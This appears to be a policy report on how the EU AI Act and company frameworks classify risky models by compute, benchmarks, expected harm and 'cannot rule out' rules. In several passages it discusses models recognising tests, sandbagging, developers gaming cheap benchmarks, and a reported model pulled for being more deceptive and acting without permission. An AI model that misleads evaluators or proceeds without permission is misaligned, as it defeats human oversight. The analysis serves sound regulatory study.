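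Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, can keep a capable model below a compute threshold. The Commission lets developers leave the compute that trained the larger model out of the smaller model's total. Suppose the ministry's supplier trains a model with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and keeps it in-house, then distils it into a smaller one with another 2 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The smaller model falls below the threshold, though much of its capability came from the larger one. The supplier has to count the compute used to generate private training answers, but that is usually small by comparison. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) warns that developers could use techniques that save training compute to avoid the extra duties. The 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act tried to close this gap by covering models distilled from a frontier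 model if their own compute cost more than $5 million.

Training compute also leaves out what happens after training, such as elicitation and the number of tokens a model may use at run time, which can both greatly change results. Research cited by the UK AI Security Institute equates elicitation with a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. If that holds, a model trained with 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations could perform like one trained with 10<sup>25</sup> to 4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, but its legal status would not change.

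### An ageing number

When the Act became law, very few models were above the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) found that, as of July 2024, one model, Inflection-2, had an officially reported figure above it, and outsiders estimated that a few more, including GPT-4, were also above it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* put the number at around 20 by early 2025. In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that people expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the coming months. Bertin Martens of the think tank Bruegel expects hundreds within a few years and wants the EU to re-examine the threshold, according to *歐盟AI法規面臨競爭與企業出走壓力 智庫籲重審標準*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

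No reliable count of systemic-risk models for late 2026 is known. Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of these models and keep it up to date, but the list can miss models whose developers haven't notified the Commission.

The Commission can change the figure without a new law, and Article 51 requires it to do so "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art. The Commission's Joint Research Centre published a study of training compute thresholds in October 2025, one of six it had commissioned from outside experts. An internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But Bertuzzi reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

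The amendments to the Act that took effect in July 2026 did not suspend or postpone the duties for general-purpose models, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains. In early October, Article 51 still set the training compute threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. The Act's scientific panel met on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. No change to the threshold is known as of December 2026.

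Raising the threshold would solve only part of the problem. As developers spend more on training, 10<sup>25</sup> operations becomes too low to single out the most advanced models. But developers also learn to train more efficiently, so the same threshold becomes too high to cover every model with a given dangerous ability. If the compute needed for that ability halves every year, a model that took 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train in 2023 could be matched on that ability with about 1.25 × 10<sup>24</sup> in 2026. Raising the threshold to 10<sup>26</sup> would leave the Commission with far fewer unremarkable models to deal with, but it would exclude even more models with that ability.

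The Act makes this harder to resolve because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the best current models. A model that could help someone make a nerve agent in 2024 can still do so after better models appear. If the Commission raised the threshold to reflect the state of the art, the older model could lose its presumption of high-impact capabilities and leave the tier, unless the Commission kept it there by a separate decision.

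Keeping the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> also has a drawback, because classification will depend more on evaluations as more ordinary models cross it. More developers will be able to argue plausibly that their model is not among the most advanced, and each of those arguments relies on benchmark results.

### Does compute track evaluability?

Training compute is a property of a model, whereas evaluability also depends on the claim and the tests. Two real models, one on each side of the EU line, illustrate the difference:

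| | A claim that tests can settle | A claim that tests cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| **Above 10<sup>25</sup>:** Llama 3 405B, a language model | It answers at least nine in ten of the ministry's medicine questions correctly | No prompting or retraining could make it useful to someone building a nerve agent |
| **Below 10<sup>25</sup>:** ESM3, a family of protein models | It predicts the shapes of a chosen set of known proteins to within a stated error | Nobody could use it to help design a more dangerous pathogen |

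Digital Magazin's *Neu: GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* cites an estimate by Austria's regulator that training Llama 3 405B took about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That is almost four times the EU threshold but below the American ones. A few hundred medicine questions would test the model's accuracy as well as they would a much smaller model's. It is far harder to establish whether the model could ever help with a nerve agent, because anyone can download it and retrain it in ways the testers didn't try.

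ESM3 is an AI model that takes a partial description of a protein's sequence, structure and function and fills in the rest. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, judged that it could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier. They describe this judgement as subjective, and cite other researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk. Ordinary tests are poorly suited to settling the disagreement, because a direct test would require making a dangerous pathogen to see whether the design worked.

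Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act doesn't meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present, although the Commission's guidelines leave room for exceptions. ESM3's training compute is below 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The model also doesn't generate human language, images or video, so it fails the Commission's main indicator of a general-purpose model, and only general-purpose models can enter the systemic-risk tier.

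The model may be even further below the threshold than they suggest. They give 1.07 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations as the training compute of the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters and is free to download. But for that size and the 771 billion tokens they report, the Commission's approximation gives about 6.5 × 10<sup>21</sup>. The published figure fits the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters, much better. If the figure belongs to that version, the smallest one, which is the easiest to misuse, would also have fallen below the lower threshold for biological models in the revoked American order.

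Training compute is still loosely related to how easily a model can be evaluated. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, so their developers can rely less on low scores, and the models may be better at recognising tests. But these problems start well below 10<sup>25</sup>. Most of the models that Nayan and colleagues studied recognised evaluations better than chance, though none had more than 32 billion parameters. By the Commission's approximation, a model of that size would need about 52 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. The largest training set among the Commission's examples has 36 trillion, so most of the models in the study were probably below the threshold.

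Some limits on testing don't depend on compute. The ministry's claim about dangerous dose advice would need about 36 million tests without a failure, whether its model took 10<sup>23</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train.

A compute threshold is therefore useful for choosing which models to scrutinize, especially because developers can apply it before training. When the ministry's supplier gives notice, the Commission has time to ask which safety claims the supplier intends to make and what evidence would support them. The Commission can't tell from the supplier's estimate of 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP whether that evidence will be good enough.

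## Thresholds set on capabilities and benchmark scores

The EU AI Act puts a model in its stricter tier if the model has high-impact capabilities, and training compute only creates a presumption that it does. Article 3(64) defines these capabilities by reference to those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models" and sets no fixed level. The word "recorded" suggests that only measured capabilities count.

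A model can enter the tier in two ways. Its high-impact capabilities may show up in an evaluation, including one based on benchmarks. Or the Commission can designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. To do this it uses the criteria in Annex XIII, which in the Act as adopted in 2024 are:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
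- training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- results of benchmarks and capability evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

The annex gives no weights and no pass marks for test scores. The health ministry's supplier could count its business users but couldn't look up a benchmark score at which its model would count as one of the most advanced. The Commission can add benchmarks without a new law. As of December 2026, there is no known official announcement that the Commission has designated a model on capability grounds.

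### Ranking models with a basket of benchmarks

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests how to turn the definition into a number. Outside experts wrote it for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, and it doesn't state the Commission's position.

The proposed basket contains six benchmarks. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, GPQA-diamond consists of very hard science questions, MATH-level-5 contains the hardest problems from a mathematics benchmark, and HumanEval consists of short programming tasks. The other two, subsets of SWE-Bench-verified and MLE-Bench, consist of longer engineering tasks that the model carries out with tools. The worked example uses only the first four, with results from 33 models.

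Models that do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others, so a single number can capture much of the difference between them. Principal component analysis is a standard way to find that number. It puts the scores from each test on a common scale, then looks for the weighted sum that spreads the models out as widely as possible. In the example, this sum accounts for 69% of the variation in the scores. The formula is

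Score = 2.60 × *K* + 3.27 × *S* + 2.30 × *M* + 1.98 × *C* − 5.25,

where *K*, *S*, *M* and *C* are a model's results on the knowledge test (MMLU-Pro), the science test (GPQA-diamond), the mathematics test (MATH-level-5) and the coding test (HumanEval), each written as a fraction between 0 and 1. OpenAI's GPT-4o had results of 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902, which give

2.60 × 0.735 + 3.27 × 0.439 + 2.30 × 0.476 + 1.98 × 0.902 − 5.25 ≈ 0.98.

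The report's annex gives 0.993 because it uses unrounded weights. To set the threshold, the regulator picks a reference model that it thinks is on the border of the tier, and any model that scores at least as high counts as having high-impact capabilities. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o as an arbitrary example.

The choice of reference model matters much more than the weights given to the four tests. Those weights are nearly equal on the common scale, and a plain average would rank the models in much the same way. Nine of the 33 models score at least as high as GPT-4o, but only two would qualify if the reference were OpenAI's o1-preview. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave the choice of reference to the regulator because it depends on law, policy and risk as well as statistics.

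The method and the compute presumption can give different results. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with an estimated four times the compute set by the EU threshold, but it scores 0.523, which would place it well below GPT-4o. Qwen2.5 72B has less than a fifth as many parameters and scores 1.108. If the results are sound, the benchmark score is a closer measure of what the Act defines than a count of operations is.

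Some of the results are clearly unsound. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, came 31st of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer, while the same company's DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.827. The table also lists Llama 2 7B, a small and much older model, at 73.3% on the hardest mathematics problems, slightly above o1-preview. That figure may be a statistical estimate that the team used to fill in a missing result. Hobbhahn and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and say a real version would need to be far more rigorous.

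Their checks suggest that the overall ranking is fairly stable, since about 96% of model pairs stayed in the same order when they removed any one of the four benchmarks. But a developer near the threshold needs more precision. Mistral Large scored 0.942, just below GPT-4o. Its GPQA-diamond result corresponds to 83 correct answers out of 198, and four more correct answers would have put it in the tier.

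### Cheap tests first

Running all six benchmarks on every model would be expensive, so Hobbhahn and colleagues propose testing in steps and give illustrative cut-offs. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests. The others take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with cut-offs of 40% and 45%. Only models that pass those cut-offs take the remaining tests and receive an overall score.

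This saves money, but the shortcut can contradict the full score. Suppose a model built for science and programming gets 64% on MMLU-Pro, 60% on GPQA-diamond, 90% on MATH-level-5 and 95% on HumanEval. The formula gives it 2.33, more than twice GPT-4o's score, but the first step excludes it. A developer could also avoid the tier by having its model do badly on just one inexpensive benchmark.

The proposal includes several measures against deliberate underperformance. Developers may not train a model on the test questions to raise or lower its score. They must follow a fixed procedure, and if the regulator gets a substantially better result with the same methods, the regulator's result counts. Hobbhahn and colleagues also expect developers to worry that a low score would hurt their reputation, since customers would take it as a sign of a poor model. This deterrent is weaker if a developer can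 publish a better score, obtained with its own prompts, beside the official one.

Agent tasks are harder to regulate because the result depends on the software around the model. The proposal calls for only basic tools, such as a command line, a Python interpreter and a code editor, on the grounds that ranking models doesn't require eliciting their full capabilities. This works if weak elicitation lowers every model's score by about the same amount, but DeepSeek-R1 was an exception.

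The regulator would update the benchmarks, the threshold and the test procedures every six months. Possible criteria for choosing a benchmark include more than 100 citations, a cost of no more than $1,000 and no more than three days' work for one skilled person. Developers need public questions to test their own models, but public questions can leak into training data, so the regulator might also keep a hidden set. A new, harder test would have few citations at first, so the regulator would have to waive the citation criterion to use it before models caught up.

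### Capable models and dangerous ones

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), also an outside study for the Joint Research Centre, argues that a highly capable model need not be high-risk, and that a model well behind the best may still help someone carry out a cyberattack. It proposes a dual trigger, which would classify models on a combination of general capability and harmful tendencies found by safety benchmarks.

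It isn't clear how the two conditions would combine. If a model had to meet both, the weaker but dangerous models that motivate the proposal would fall outside the tier. If either were enough, the tier could become very large, since Vanschoren notes that many models fail more than 10% of the prompts in AILuminate, a benchmark covering 12 kinds of hazard. Annex XIII is also a poor fit, because it refers to evaluations of capabilities and doesn't mention harmful tendencies. The Commission might have to amend it before a safety score could count on its own.

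To save money, Vanschoren would start with general capability tests and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Most models that scored low on capability and passed the quick checks would be exempt from detailed safety tests, unless they were meant for a sensitive field. The protein model ESM3 cannot answer English-language exam questions, so it would undergo the detailed tests only if somebody had already recognised it as a sensitive biological tool.

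Vanschoren concedes that safety benchmarks lack common standards, that those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage, and that skilled attackers may find ways around a fixed list of questions. Some of the tests the report calls safety benchmarks also measure capability. Its example for loss of control is METR's time horizon, so a dual trigger that relied on it would partly count capability twice.

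*How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) supports these doubts with a wider review of 210 safety benchmarks. It found that 81% tested only for known risks with predefined triggers. Another 33 benchmarks looked for new forms of known risks, and only two looked for entirely unforeseen behaviour. The review also found that 79% reduced safety to a pass or fail rate, and only 36 benchmarks distinguished harms by severity. With a simple failure rate, an offensive joke and usable instructions for a nerve agent could each count as one failure.

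The safety half of the trigger would also miss a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

### What popular benchmarks leave out

The benchmarks that developers most often publish would not fill the gap. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies named in the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they meet their duties under the Act. The model's answers had first agreed well with those of experts on a sample of 597 questions.

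| What the Code names | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

The large numbers are less impressive than they look. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, the older version of MMLU-Pro. Prandi and colleagues include them because a wrong answer to a factual question can be called a hallucination. They also count 115,700 questions in MMLU, but its exam has about 14,000, and most of the rest are probably practice questions distributed with it.

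The low numbers don't show that nobody tests for these dangers, because Prandi and colleagues left out coding and mathematics benchmarks, and their six benchmarks don't include the specialist tests that laboratories use for biological or cyber risks. But a supplier that gave the Commission only its scores on these six would provide almost no direct evidence about loss of control.

General benchmarks can still be useful for classification. A basket of benchmarks meant to identify the most advanced models only needs to track general ability, and it can do that without questions about evading oversight. The lack of such questions matters once a model has been classified as one of the most advanced and its developer has to show that particular dangers are under control.

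### Starting from the expected harm

Companies' own thresholds don't give regulators a common standard either. In April 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as having "High" cyber capability and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the same simulated attack, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold for it to trigger. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes minimum thresholds for every company. Its thresholds for cyber and biological misuse start from expected harm.

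For each kind of attack, expected annual harm is

*N* × *P* × *h*,

where *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* is the chance that one succeeds and *h* is the harm from a success. AI's contribution is the harm expected with the model minus the harm expected without it. To estimate the effect on ransomware attacks against large companies, for example, Anterola and colleagues start with 50,000 attempts a year and assume that a model like Mythos Preview adds 10%. If 60% of these 5,000 extra attempts succeed and each success costs $4 million, the added harm is $12 billion a year.

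Anterola and colleagues put the total damage from ten kinds of attack at $67.9 billion a year for a model at that level that anyone can use through a public interface. They compare this with $1 billion, the figure in the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53. The comparison is rough because the law refers to damage from a single incident, while their total covers a year of mostly small crimes.

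The estimate depends little on the test result. The 60% comes from Mythos Preview's success rate in a simulated attack. For a model that never completed the attack, the total would still be $49.9 billion, mainly from phishing and other common crimes, so even that model would exceed a $1 billion limit. The team assumed the inputs for those common crimes, choosing them so that the baseline adds up to an outside estimate of $500 billion in annual cybercrime damage, a figure that could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

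Anterola and colleagues therefore don't base their cyber threshold on the dollar figure. They would require stronger safeguards once a model completed all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated corporate network, using a budget of 100 million tokens and a fixed test setup. Mythos Preview did this in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two of ten, while no model before 2026 had done it. Fixing the budget matters because performance was still improving with more tokens at 100 million.

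The proposed rule's safeguard against one lucky run deciding the result does not work. The rule applies only when the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate is above zero, but with the type of interval the team chose, a single success always meets that condition. One success in ten runs, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25%. If the rule required a lower end above 5%, Mythos Preview would still cross the threshold, with a lower end of 26%, but GPT-5.5 would not, with one of 2.5%. The regulator would then have to justify the 5% figure, a problem the team had hoped to avoid by choosing zero.

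A model can also stay below the threshold by chance. If it completes the attack 10% of the time, it has a 35% chance of failing all ten attempts.

### The missing inputs

The harm estimate also depends on who can use the model. To bring it below $1 billion, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. To check this, an auditor would have to piece together measurements from standards bodies, certification laboratories and security reports, and some of them may not be public. They include:

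- how often identity checks let the wrong customers in
- how often monitoring misses misuse
- how often users get around the model's refusals
- how often attackers take over accounts or steal the model's weights

Anterola and colleagues assign their own values to the effect of such controls and leave out AI's benefit to defenders. No existing body could enforce a common threshold across companies.

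For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set a threshold. They divide an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection, and multiply the chances of success at each stage. A model may contain a lot of information about the early stages while the attacker still can't produce or deliver the weapon. Researchers can't check the estimates against past cases, because modern examples of sophisticated attacks are so rare that the base rate is effectively zero. They also found no test that covers the full process, still leaves room for higher scores, and has been validated by more than one company.

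Existing trials show how hard it can be to tell whether a model has crossed a numerical threshold. In one series, Anthropic measured how much its models improved people's scores on written laboratory protocols. Claude Opus 4.5 improved them 1.97-fold, just under Anthropic's warning threshold of two, but the trial was small and the published figure had no confidence interval. The true effect could easily have been above two. The next model appeared to help slightly less, which could be because it was less capable, because of random variation, or because it recognised that it was being tested.

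For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues base the threshold on the speed of progress instead of expected harm. A company would cross it if its models improved at least five times faster than the historical trend for at least three months. They measure progress with an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. On Anthropic's version of the index, the company's best score rose from 145 to 161 in 134 days, ending with Mythos Preview. That is about 44 points a year, or 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16. The calculation can't show whether AI caused the acceleration. It also covers only past progress, to which the newest model had not yet contributed.

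### When all the leading models score alike

All these thresholds depend on tests whose results still reflect differences in capability. Suppose every leading model scores 98% on each of the four benchmarks in the worked example. Under the formula, each model gets 4.70, and a perfect score would be 4.90. A far more capable successor could therefore gain at most 0.20 points, about the difference between GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini.

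A weaker model that also reached 98% would enter the tier with them. The regulator could raise the threshold to 4.75, but then a few lucky guesses or faulty questions would determine which models were in the tier.

Hobbhahn and colleagues would retire a benchmark once the three most capable models came within one percentage point of its maximum. At 98%, all four benchmarks would stay in use. The rule can fail if some of the official answers are wrong. If 5% were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 95%, and the benchmark would never be retired. The regulator may lower the maximum to allow for this, but only after someone has found the errors.

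Replacing the benchmarks would also require the regulator to run the reference model and the other models in its table on the new tests, then recalculate the weights. If the developer had withdrawn the reference model, the regulator would need to choose another. Models could also move in or out of the tier even though the models themselves had not changed, just as METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% when METR enlarged its set of tasks.

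The consequences of a tie depend on what the threshold measures:

| Threshold | When leading models score near the maximum |
|---|---|
| Rank on a basket of benchmarks | Weaker models that tie with the leaders enter the tier |
| Completing a simulated cyberattack | The trigger still catches them, but can't show which could break into better-defended networks |
| Speed of progress on an index | Measured progress slows, so a real acceleration may go unnoticed |
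| Failure rate on safety benchmarks | Models that are safe and models that recognise the test may both avoid the trigger |

The cyber threshold is the most robust because it depends on whether a model can complete a particular attack. A model that has done so remains above the threshold even if every competitor can do it too. For this reason, Anterola and colleagues propose further thresholds for finding unknown software flaws and breaking into well-defended systems. The regulator would need a separate test for each, ready before the leading models could reliably pass the previous one.

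If its benchmarks failed, the Commission could still designate a model based on its training compute or number of users, which would keep the developer under the stricter duties. But the developer would still have to assess the model's dangers, and neither criterion could replace a test that no longer showed what the model could do.

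## Rules for when tests cannot rule a danger out

A regulator that waits for a test to prove a model dangerous may act too late, especially once the tests are too easy for the leading models. Some rules therefore require stricter safeguards as soon as a developer can no longer rule out that its model has a dangerous capability, even if nobody has seen the model use it.

Suppose the health ministry's supplier must add safeguards to any model that could give a beginner real help with making a nerve agent. What it has to do depends on the test results and on which kind of rule applies:

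| What the tests show | Rule that waits for proof | "Cannot rule out" rule |
|---|---|---|
| The model produced a working recipe | Add safeguards | Add safeguards |
| Strong evidence that the model lacks the knowledge | No change | No change |
| Neither of these | No change | Add safeguards |

The rules differ only in the last row. In that row, the model has done nothing to trigger the safeguards, but the supplier must add them because its evaluations were inconclusive.

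The same difference appears when a test gives a number. Let *L* and *U* be the lower and upper ends of the confidence interval for a model's ability, and *T* the threshold. A rule that requires proof applies when *L* > *T*, and a "cannot rule out" rule applies when *U* ≥ *T*. METR's interval for the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. If the threshold were 20 hours, only the "cannot rule out" rule would apply.

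The choice of rule changes what a developer gains from testing. Under the first rule, poor tests help a developer because they produce wide intervals, which keep *L* low. Under the second, a developer with a harmless model has a reason to test more. If further tasks narrowed the interval to between 10 and 18 hours, the safeguards would no longer be required.

### The EU Code of Practice

The most detailed official text of this kind is the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts wrote for developers of systemic-risk models. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed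 only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

A signatory must define risk tiers for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A tier is a level of risk described mainly by what the model can do. Each tier must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. The signatory writes the tiers itself and must explain how they keep the risk acceptable.

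The company must add a safety margin when it compares a model with the tiers. The margin has to allow for weak elicitation, the past accuracy of similar assessments, later improvements in the model, and safeguards that attackers get around. The Code gives no figure for the margin. Suppose the company's tests put its model 80% of the way to the nerve-agent tier, but its earlier tests typically captured only two thirds of a model's real ability. The corrected figure would be 120%, so the company should treat the tier as reached.

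The default is in Measure 4.2, which lets a company proceed with a model's development, release or use only if its risks "are determined to be acceptable". An absence of bad results is therefore not enough. The Code has no separate provision for inconclusive tests, but its measures together lead to this procedure:

1. The company takes the uncertainty into account in its safety margin.
2. If it can still determine that the risk is acceptable, it may proceed. It can rely on safeguards for this, so it doesn't have to settle what the model could do without them.
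3. If it cannot, it must make the risk acceptable before proceeding. It withholds, restricts or recalls the model as necessary, adds safeguards, and repeats the assessment.

An inconclusive test therefore doesn't prevent a supplier from releasing a model. The supplier could assume that the model had reached the nerve-agent tier, block dangerous chemistry questions, test the block, and release the model. The supplier also makes the determination itself, although the Commission could investigate using its powers under the AI Act.

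The Code also sets standards for the tests. They must have internal validity, which includes large enough samples and checks for leaked questions, and external validity, so that results are a fair guide to behaviour outside the test. Other people must be able to reproduce the results. Testers have to match the elicitation skills of the attackers they are worried about and minimise the risk of sandbagging. They should have enough computing power and, where appropriate, a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The ministry's two weeks of nerve-agent tests would be half that minimum.

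Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The first is when the company searched early and found nobody suitable, though it must then account for the extra uncertainty. The second is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The new model must score no higher than the old one on a set of light benchmarks, a condition it could meet even if it were far more capable, for example if both scored 98%. The company must also know of no difference between the models that would materially increase the risk, so it couldn't rely on equal scores if it had other evidence that the new model was more dangerous.

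Before release, the company sends the Commission's AI Office a report that explains why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The company must update the report if developments "materially undermine the external validity of model evaluations". It would probably have to do so if it discovered that its model had recognised the safety tests, even if the model hadn't changed. This requirement is the closest the Code comes to an evaluability threshold, but the Code doesn't specify how much loss of validity is material, and it gives the company "a reasonable amount of time" to finish the update.

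One of the Code's recitals invokes the precautionary principle for risks that can't yet be fully assessed from scientific data. Its only stated consequence is that companies should consider trends in AI development and adoption when they identify risks.

### What companies promise

Developers' own policies often start from the opposite default. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt deployment or development if dangerous capabilities emerge before the safeguards are ready. As worded, these commitments don't cover cases where a developer can't tell whether a capability has emerged. Developers also state in these policies that they intend to elicit a model's full capabilities, but this helps only if they can tell when they have succeeded.

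OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. It also states that OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when the company was "unable to rule out" that they had reached it, even without direct evidence.

OpenAI first runs automated tests that stand in for the dangerous task. A low score can help to rule out a capability, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has it. This reasoning works if the test is easier than the real task and requires some of the same skills. For example, a model probably can't help anyone make a nerve agent if it can't name the ingredients, but it may be of little practical use even if it can.

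Under California's SB 53, large frontier developers face fines if they break their own safety frameworks. OpenAI presented its framework in May 2026 as a response to this law and the EU Code (OpenAI, 2026). Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

In its framework, OpenAI reports what it has done "out of an abundance of caution" but doesn't promise to do it again. If OpenAI couldn't rule out a dangerous capability in a model next year and released it without extra safeguards, a court might find that the company had broken no commitment. OpenAI does commit to "appropriate safety margins", but a court would have to decide what margin was appropriate.

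Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries, and found that vague wording was common. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development. The study predates OpenAI's 2026 framework, and it measured only written promises, so a careful company with a short document could score badly. A company that matched its best competitor on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores can't be due entirely to the field's immaturity.

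### Three precautionary classifications

OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework has two levels for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. In July 2025, the company treated ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, as High for biological and chemical risks, although it had no definitive evidence that the system had reached that level. In February 2026, it did the same for cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

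OpenAI took precautions with GPT-6 Astra before it concluded that the model had Critical cyber capability. On 7 August 2026, it determined that the model might have this capability. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a top cyber tier for models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. The company classified Astra as Critical on 1 September.

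According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI had already extended its monitoring during those 25 days to every use of Astra that involved tools. It had also applied its strictest security controls to the model and kept a significant number of research tasks paused until it could move them to safer environments. The monitoring increased the computing power needed to run the models it covered by an estimated 20%. OpenAI also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, but this pause followed the Hugging Face attack as well as the evidence about Astra, so the classification may not have caused it.

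The Astra case shows that a developer can apply the rule before it has proof, with consequences that the company evidently found bearable. It doesn't show how often the precaution is unnecessary. Calculating that would require knowing whether ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex really had High capability, and OpenAI used the precautionary label because it didn't know.

OpenAI cancelled the release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests found it more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to push ahead without permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Because the tests detected the problem, a rule that applies only once tests show a danger would have been enough in this case.

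### Making developers defend their tests

In all these cases, the developer decides whether its own tests have ruled a danger out. *Declare and Justify*, by Barnett and Thiergart, proposes taking that decision away from the developer by having outside experts judge the assumptions behind the tests. If the developer can't justify those assumptions, a model's failure on a test task shows only that it failed that test, and the developer has no good evidence that the model is safe.

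They also list seven assumptions behind predictions about future models, in addition to those behind tests of existing ones. Developers make these predictions by looking for precursors, which are weaker abilities that they expect to appear before a dangerous one.

| Assumption | Can a developer justify it? |
|---|---|
| Testers have considered every way the next models could cause harm | Perhaps eventually for misuse by people; not for systems acting on their own |
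| The test tasks are a good measure of the precursors | Perhaps for misuse; unclear for systems acting on their own |
| The dangerous ability can't appear without the precursors | Not rigorously at present |
| Testers have fully elicited the precursors | Perhaps for misuse; unclear for systems acting on their own |
| Enough training compute separates the precursors from the dangerous ability | Not robustly |
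| Testers track everything that makes models more capable | Possibly, if developers report honestly |
| Forecasts from the tests are accurate | Not yet, because nobody has a track record |

The compute gap matters because developers test at intervals. Suppose a developer tests a model each time its training compute doubles, and the dangerous ability takes only 1.5 times as much compute as the precursor. Both abilities could appear between two tests, giving the developer no warning.

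Barnett and Thiergart would let development of a high-risk system continue only if the experts judged that the assumptions hold "with very high probability". This standard is much stricter than the EU Code, which lets a company respond to doubts about a capability by adding safeguards. Based on the assessments in the table, no developer could currently meet the standard for systems that might act on their own.

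Whether that counts against the proposal depends on how dangerous one thinks it is to continue without better tests. People who expect such a system to be catastrophic if the tests are wrong will think a rule that stops development until testing improves is working as intended, but people who think catastrophe is unlikely will think it halts useful work because nobody has solved a hard scientific problem. The argument about assumptions shows only that the evidence is weak, so it doesn't settle this disagreement.

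The duty to publish assumptions would be useful even without the halt. If the ministry's supplier had to publish the fact that its testers considered only questions in English, an outside chemist could point out the omission before release.

### Systems that can mislead their examiners

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing proposed five red lines for AI. Four concern particular dangers, such as helping people build weapons of mass destruction. The fifth, which concerns evaluation, is that no AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four.

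A regulator can't enforce that line by waiting for proof that a model has crossed it, because such a model would produce reassuring results. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, which fits better, a model would count as over the line until its developer showed that it was unable to mislead examiners in this way. The developer would need evidence beyond the model's own answers.

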